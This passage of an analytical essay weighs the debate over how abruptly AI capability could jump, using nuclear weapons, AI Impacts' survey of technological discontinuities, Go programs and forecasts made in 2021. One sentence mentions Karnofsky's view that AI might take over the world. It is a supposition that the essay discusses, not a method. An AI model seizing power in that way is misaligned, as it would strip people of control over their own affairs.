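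But spending is a poor guide to the importance of insight, because good scientists were hard to find even though they did not cost much to hire. Some key ideas were easy once people knew about fission. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realized within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Others were much harder. In 1939 Francis Perrin estimated that a bare sphere of uranium would need to weigh 44 tons to sustain a chain reaction. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, and estimated that "a pound or two" would be enough.

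Their idea was a secret in Thiel's sense. The American programme missed it for two years, until the British explained it, and the Germans apparently never considered it. But the bomb was expensive even for those who knew the secret. A 1941 British report estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that.

Some of this expense came from another missed idea. During the war, teams in several countries tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, using existing engineering techniques. Their machines were about fifty times as efficient as other methods. A wartime project with better ideas might therefore have needed far less industry. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that a well-funded project can miss the best approach,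 although it also shows how hard such an approach can be to find, even when several governments badly want it.

### What a four-year lead was worth

Christiano made his largest concessions in 2018. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he called the arguments for a nuclear jump "really strong, much stronger than any other technology". He wrote that physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, and that success in war depends heavily on how much energy a weapon can carry. A belief in continuous progress therefore did not imply a strong prediction about the bomb. He added that nuclear power, where energy density matters less, did not seem to have been a major jump.

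He estimated that building the bomb took about four years, and that nuclear weapons needed another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives on cost. He thought a four-year lead would have given a country a decisive strategic advantage, while a two-year lead probably would not. He thought any other technology would require a much longer lead. He asked readers to correct him.

One reader pointed out that the United States had a lead of just over four years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, but did not dominate the Soviet Union in that time. Bombs were scarce, with readers' figures for the American stockpile in 1948 ranging from barely a dozen to just under a hundred. The B-29 bombers that carried them were slow, and the new jet fighters could have shot many of them down. The attacks on Japan had succeeded partly because nobody was watching for a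 lone bomber with such a weapon. Another reader thought that a four-year lead in tanks, fighter aircraft or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War, which would make the bomb less special than Christiano supposed.

Other readers defended Christiano's conclusion. One argued that cost was the wrong measure because a single bomber that got through could cripple a city, and suggested using the time needed to destroy each target instead.

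The American government never tried to use its monopoly to the full, so we can't tell from history how much the lead was worth. Still, the shortage of bombs is a strong objection to treating the bomb's effects as instantaneous. Explosive power per kilogram jumped in a day, but building an arsenal that could devastate a large country took years. One reader noted that software has no such delay, because people can copy a finished program almost at once. If AGI needs little extra hardware to run in large numbers, the slow growth of the nuclear stockpile is little reassurance.

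### A superbomb foreseen in 1800

Bensinger used the bomb for a different purpose in the later discussion that Christiano and colleagues published. He imagined an alien telling him in 1800 that totally new physics would one day let people build bombs that could destroy cities. He thought it would not be absurd, on hearing this, to think that a lone scientist might build the first one, because most of the surprise lies in such bombs being possible at all. The real bombs needed rare materials and giant factories, but this was due to physics that nobody in 1800 could have known.

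He then asked whether such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He thought the history of boats and buildings was almost worthless for this question, and that only the relevant physics could give a confident answer. He said Ngo's point about the rarity of great insights was no use here, because knowing how hard a bomb is to develop does not help predict how large its explosion will be.

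Shah applied his 5% starting figure to the atmosphere scenario, and agreed that "entirely new physics" was a reason to revise it. But he would expect nothing special to happen the first time a conventional bomb was big enough to demolish a football stadium. He thought AI was more like the conventional bomb, since AGI might just be existing AI scaled up.

Bensinger said he was reasoning from humans, not from mysterious new physics. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a bomb that used processes like those in the Sun. Shah answered that people in 1800 might have thought the Sun was an ordinary fire, only much bigger. In that case, he said, they should have stayed near 5% unless they knew that the Sun could not be an ordinary fire.

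Bensinger is right about the bomb for the period after physicists discovered fission. They could then learn more about future weapons from calculating the energy in one uranium atom than from eleven centuries of data on explosives. The Manhattan Project's scientists also used calculations to decide whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But nobody could have done these calculations in 1800, when Shah's low starting figure would have been a sensible guess.

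But physicists had useful evidence long before they discovered fission. By the middle of the nineteenth century, they had worked out that a Sun made of coal would burn out in a few thousand years, so it needed a stronger source of energy than fire, although they didn't know what that source was. Bensinger thinks human intelligence is similar evidence about AI, but Shah disagrees.

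## How often technologies jump, and whether AI has

To find out how common jumps are, AI Impacts offered bounties in 2015 for examples of sudden technological progress. Its researchers checked the suggestions they received, along with their own, against historical data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

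For each example, the researchers looked for a measure with usable records. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* suggests the amount of cotton ginned per person per day. The researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier data, then worked out how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. If the fastest ships had gained one knot every ten years, a ship that beat the expected record by five knots would count as a 50-year jump. A jump counted as "robust" only if Grace judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

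Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years.

| Year | Event | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure, from about 13 to 62.5 metres |
| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size, to about five times the previous largest by weight |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Time to send a short message, from over a week to hours |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | The same measure, by a wider margin |
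| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude reached, from about 1 mile to 25 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing, to about four times the liner record |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York, from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
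| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconductor, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five of these, including the Eiffel Tower, were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 were at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to support firm conclusions about them.

### Why the Flyer is missing

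The Flyer isn't on the list because AI Impacts had no measure on which it did well. Its top speed was about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. It would have done much better on a measure of powered flight time, since the earlier record was close to zero.

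Aircraft appear on the list in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in about 16 hours in a modified bomber. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the non-stop speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they had the range, the record jumped because it reflected all those gains in speed at once.

The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to go far. Grace calculated that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest would require a speed of about 7,000 knots, which was already hundreds of years ahead of the trend. Someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

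These two cases show how steady progress in a technology can suddenly change what people can do with it. They support Christiano's view of how technologies improve, but also Yudkowsky's warning that the effects may be abrupt. A forecaster would have needed to follow the range of aircraft or rockets as well as the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting uncertain ones, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. (Grace's post gives the total number of measures as both 37 and 38.) Only three measures were meant to track value for money, and none of them had a jump.

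This broadly fits Christiano's claim that jumps are rarer in things people care about. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. The Paris Gun let Germany shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building.

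The missile, like the bomb, fits the underinvestment explanation less well, since governments spent heavily on it. With the superconductor, the obstacle was partly physicists' mistaken belief that a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Grace left open whether jumps become rarer when more people are trying to improve a measure, which is the question that matters most to Christiano's argument.

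Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends appeared at a glance to have changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. After the first ceramic superconductor in 1986, for example, researchers raised the record temperature for superconductivity from about 30 to 125 kelvin in two years. If this pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

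### Why the survey can't give a base rate

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. But people had suggested many of the examples because they looked abrupt, so Grace treated this as at best an upper bound for technology in general. Large jumps accounted for about 14% of progress in the average trend, but occurred only about once per thousand years of data. Four of the ten events came from three measures of crossing the Atlantic.

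The results also depend on the choice of curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, posted a different count in a comment under the December 2021 transcript. He had first published it in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which looks at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had probably not chosen them for being abrupt. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He thought 12 of the 50 (24%) had big jumps, including aviation, nuclear technology, printing and radar.

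Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies, which allows a partial check of this guess. He had marked seven of those as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three.

Shah, who had suggested 5% as a starting figure, accepted that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history. But he was asking about a jump at a particular moment, when AI first reaches roughly human level. Sempere had estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Combined with the 24%, this gives a technology picked at random only about a 1% chance of a big jump in a given five-year period. Shah had other reasons to go below 5%, including sixty years of work on AI and the lack of anything specific that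 should cause a jump.

This calculation assumes that a jump is as likely when AGI arrives as at any other point in the history of AI, while Yudkowsky thinks one is especially likely then. So it can't settle the argument, though it shows how much of his case has to come from claims about intelligence.

Karnofsky's worry about start-ups is a reason to lower the estimate further. Sempere's list contains technologies important enough for someone to have written their history, so it leaves out most of the promised breakthroughs that failed. Anyone judging a promise in advance has to count those failures too. But Karnofsky made an exception for the idea that AI might take over the world, because he thought he had good reasons for it that did not apply to other technologies.

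One reader of Sempere's original post thought the exercise was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight anyone can find a measure that rose smoothly. The reader suggested asking how a change looked to large groups that had to respond to it, such as the Aztecs facing European ships. Sempere answered that his count already allowed for this. For example, radar improved in steps during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump because progress was so fast, and it made German submarines much less effective. The reader's test is closer to what matters in a takeoff, but it is hard to apply to 50 technologies, and AI Impacts didn't try.

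### Go: ten years early

AI Impacts studied two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no large jump in either. Progress in chess was so smooth that a data point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out. In image recognition, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend, and that trend was based on a very short record. AI Impacts did not study Go, where Christiano conceded there was a bigger jump.

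Christiano estimated in a September 2021 discussion, which he and colleagues published, that Go programs had improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year since 1980. By his estimate, the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015 was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, so it was not far ahead of the trend. The larger jump came with its successor, which Christiano called AlphaZero and estimated to be about eight stones stronger than that version.

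His estimate of AlphaZero's lead grew as he went through the numbers. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and programs had been improving by about 200 points a year. That amounted to 16 years of progress in five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and some more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His final guess was still "probably 10 years ahead", which would only just count as a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale.

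Christiano's explanation, that a large laboratory had taken up a neglected problem, fits the case well, but he gave it five years after the event. When Yudkowsky asked whether he had predicted AlphaGo's success at the time, Christiano pointed to an earlier research paper that he thought had made the success easy to predict, and said his graph of the trend dated from 2014. He did not produce a forecast of his own. Yudkowsky's record was no better, since he had not disagreed with forecasters who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol.

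The underinvestment explanation is only useful for forecasting if people can tell in advance which fields are neglected. Whether a field looks neglected depends on how broadly they define it. In 1900 few people were working on aeroplanes, but many more were working on flight if balloons and airships count.

### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano expected single ideas worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power to become rarer as the AI field grew. An early test came that November with EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky first described it as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". In the discussion published as Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano replied that this was a fairly neglected benchmark and that he could believe an outside estimate of a fourfold gain. He estimated that the two previous years had brought gains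 of about four times and two times. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and conceded a "Bayes point", a small amount of evidence for Christiano's view.

Christiano said his view would be in trouble if clever insights in uncrowded areas led to big AI applications. He expected the work that leads to transformative AI to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. So far he has been right about this, since the leading systems of 2026 come from well-funded companies that have spent years improving language models.

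The evidence on single ideas is more mixed. In 2021 Christiano predicted that the computing power needed for a given AI task would usually take more than a year to halve. In 2024 Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range of 5 to 14 months includes halving times longer than a year, so Christiano could be right, but their central estimate is faster than he expected.

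In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of those gains to the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Christiano had thought that well-tuned LSTMs were only about three times less efficient than transformers. Gundlach's team found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so this one idea mattered far more than it first seemed to. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on insights, although the benefit arrived gradually as companies built bigger models.

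The best candidate for a big idea since 2021 is probably reasoning training, which uses trial and error to teach a language model to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and it was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. In 2021 Christiano thought bigger models, perhaps with a different training objective, would fix GPT-3's lack of understanding, while Yudkowsky expected the fix to take a major change in architecture. Reasoning training changes the objective more than the architecture, so it is closer to what Christiano expected.

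Spending also supports Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said that if particular AGI projects began to cost more than $50 billion, observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The comparison is inexact, because data centres also serve customers, and published estimates for training a single model in 2025 were mostly in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But investors were clearly putting large sums into AI well before anyone had built AGI, as Christiano had predicted.

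Yudkowsky made the better forecast about mathematics. In November 2021 Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had.

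Christiano had also given a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events fitted his view better. The proof came in November 2026, without such growth. Christiano later remarked that such a proof would not be very surprising, and an event with a one-in-three chance shouldn't be very surprising. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of it, the result would favour his view over Christiano's by only three to one. Slow adoption could also explain why growth had not risen as much, as it could in Christiano's original test.

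The speed of the progress is more striking than the order. Yudkowsky had correctly predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. Christiano was also right to expect that AI would take years, not decades, to go from the level of a typical high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. But AI then took only 16 months to go from a gold medal in a school contest to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

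This doesn't have to mean the underlying ability jumped. A proof either works or doesn't, so steady improvement can end in a sudden result, as it did when aircraft first had the range to cross the Atlantic. The evaluator METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. But few people in 2021 would have known which point on that steady trend corresponded to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
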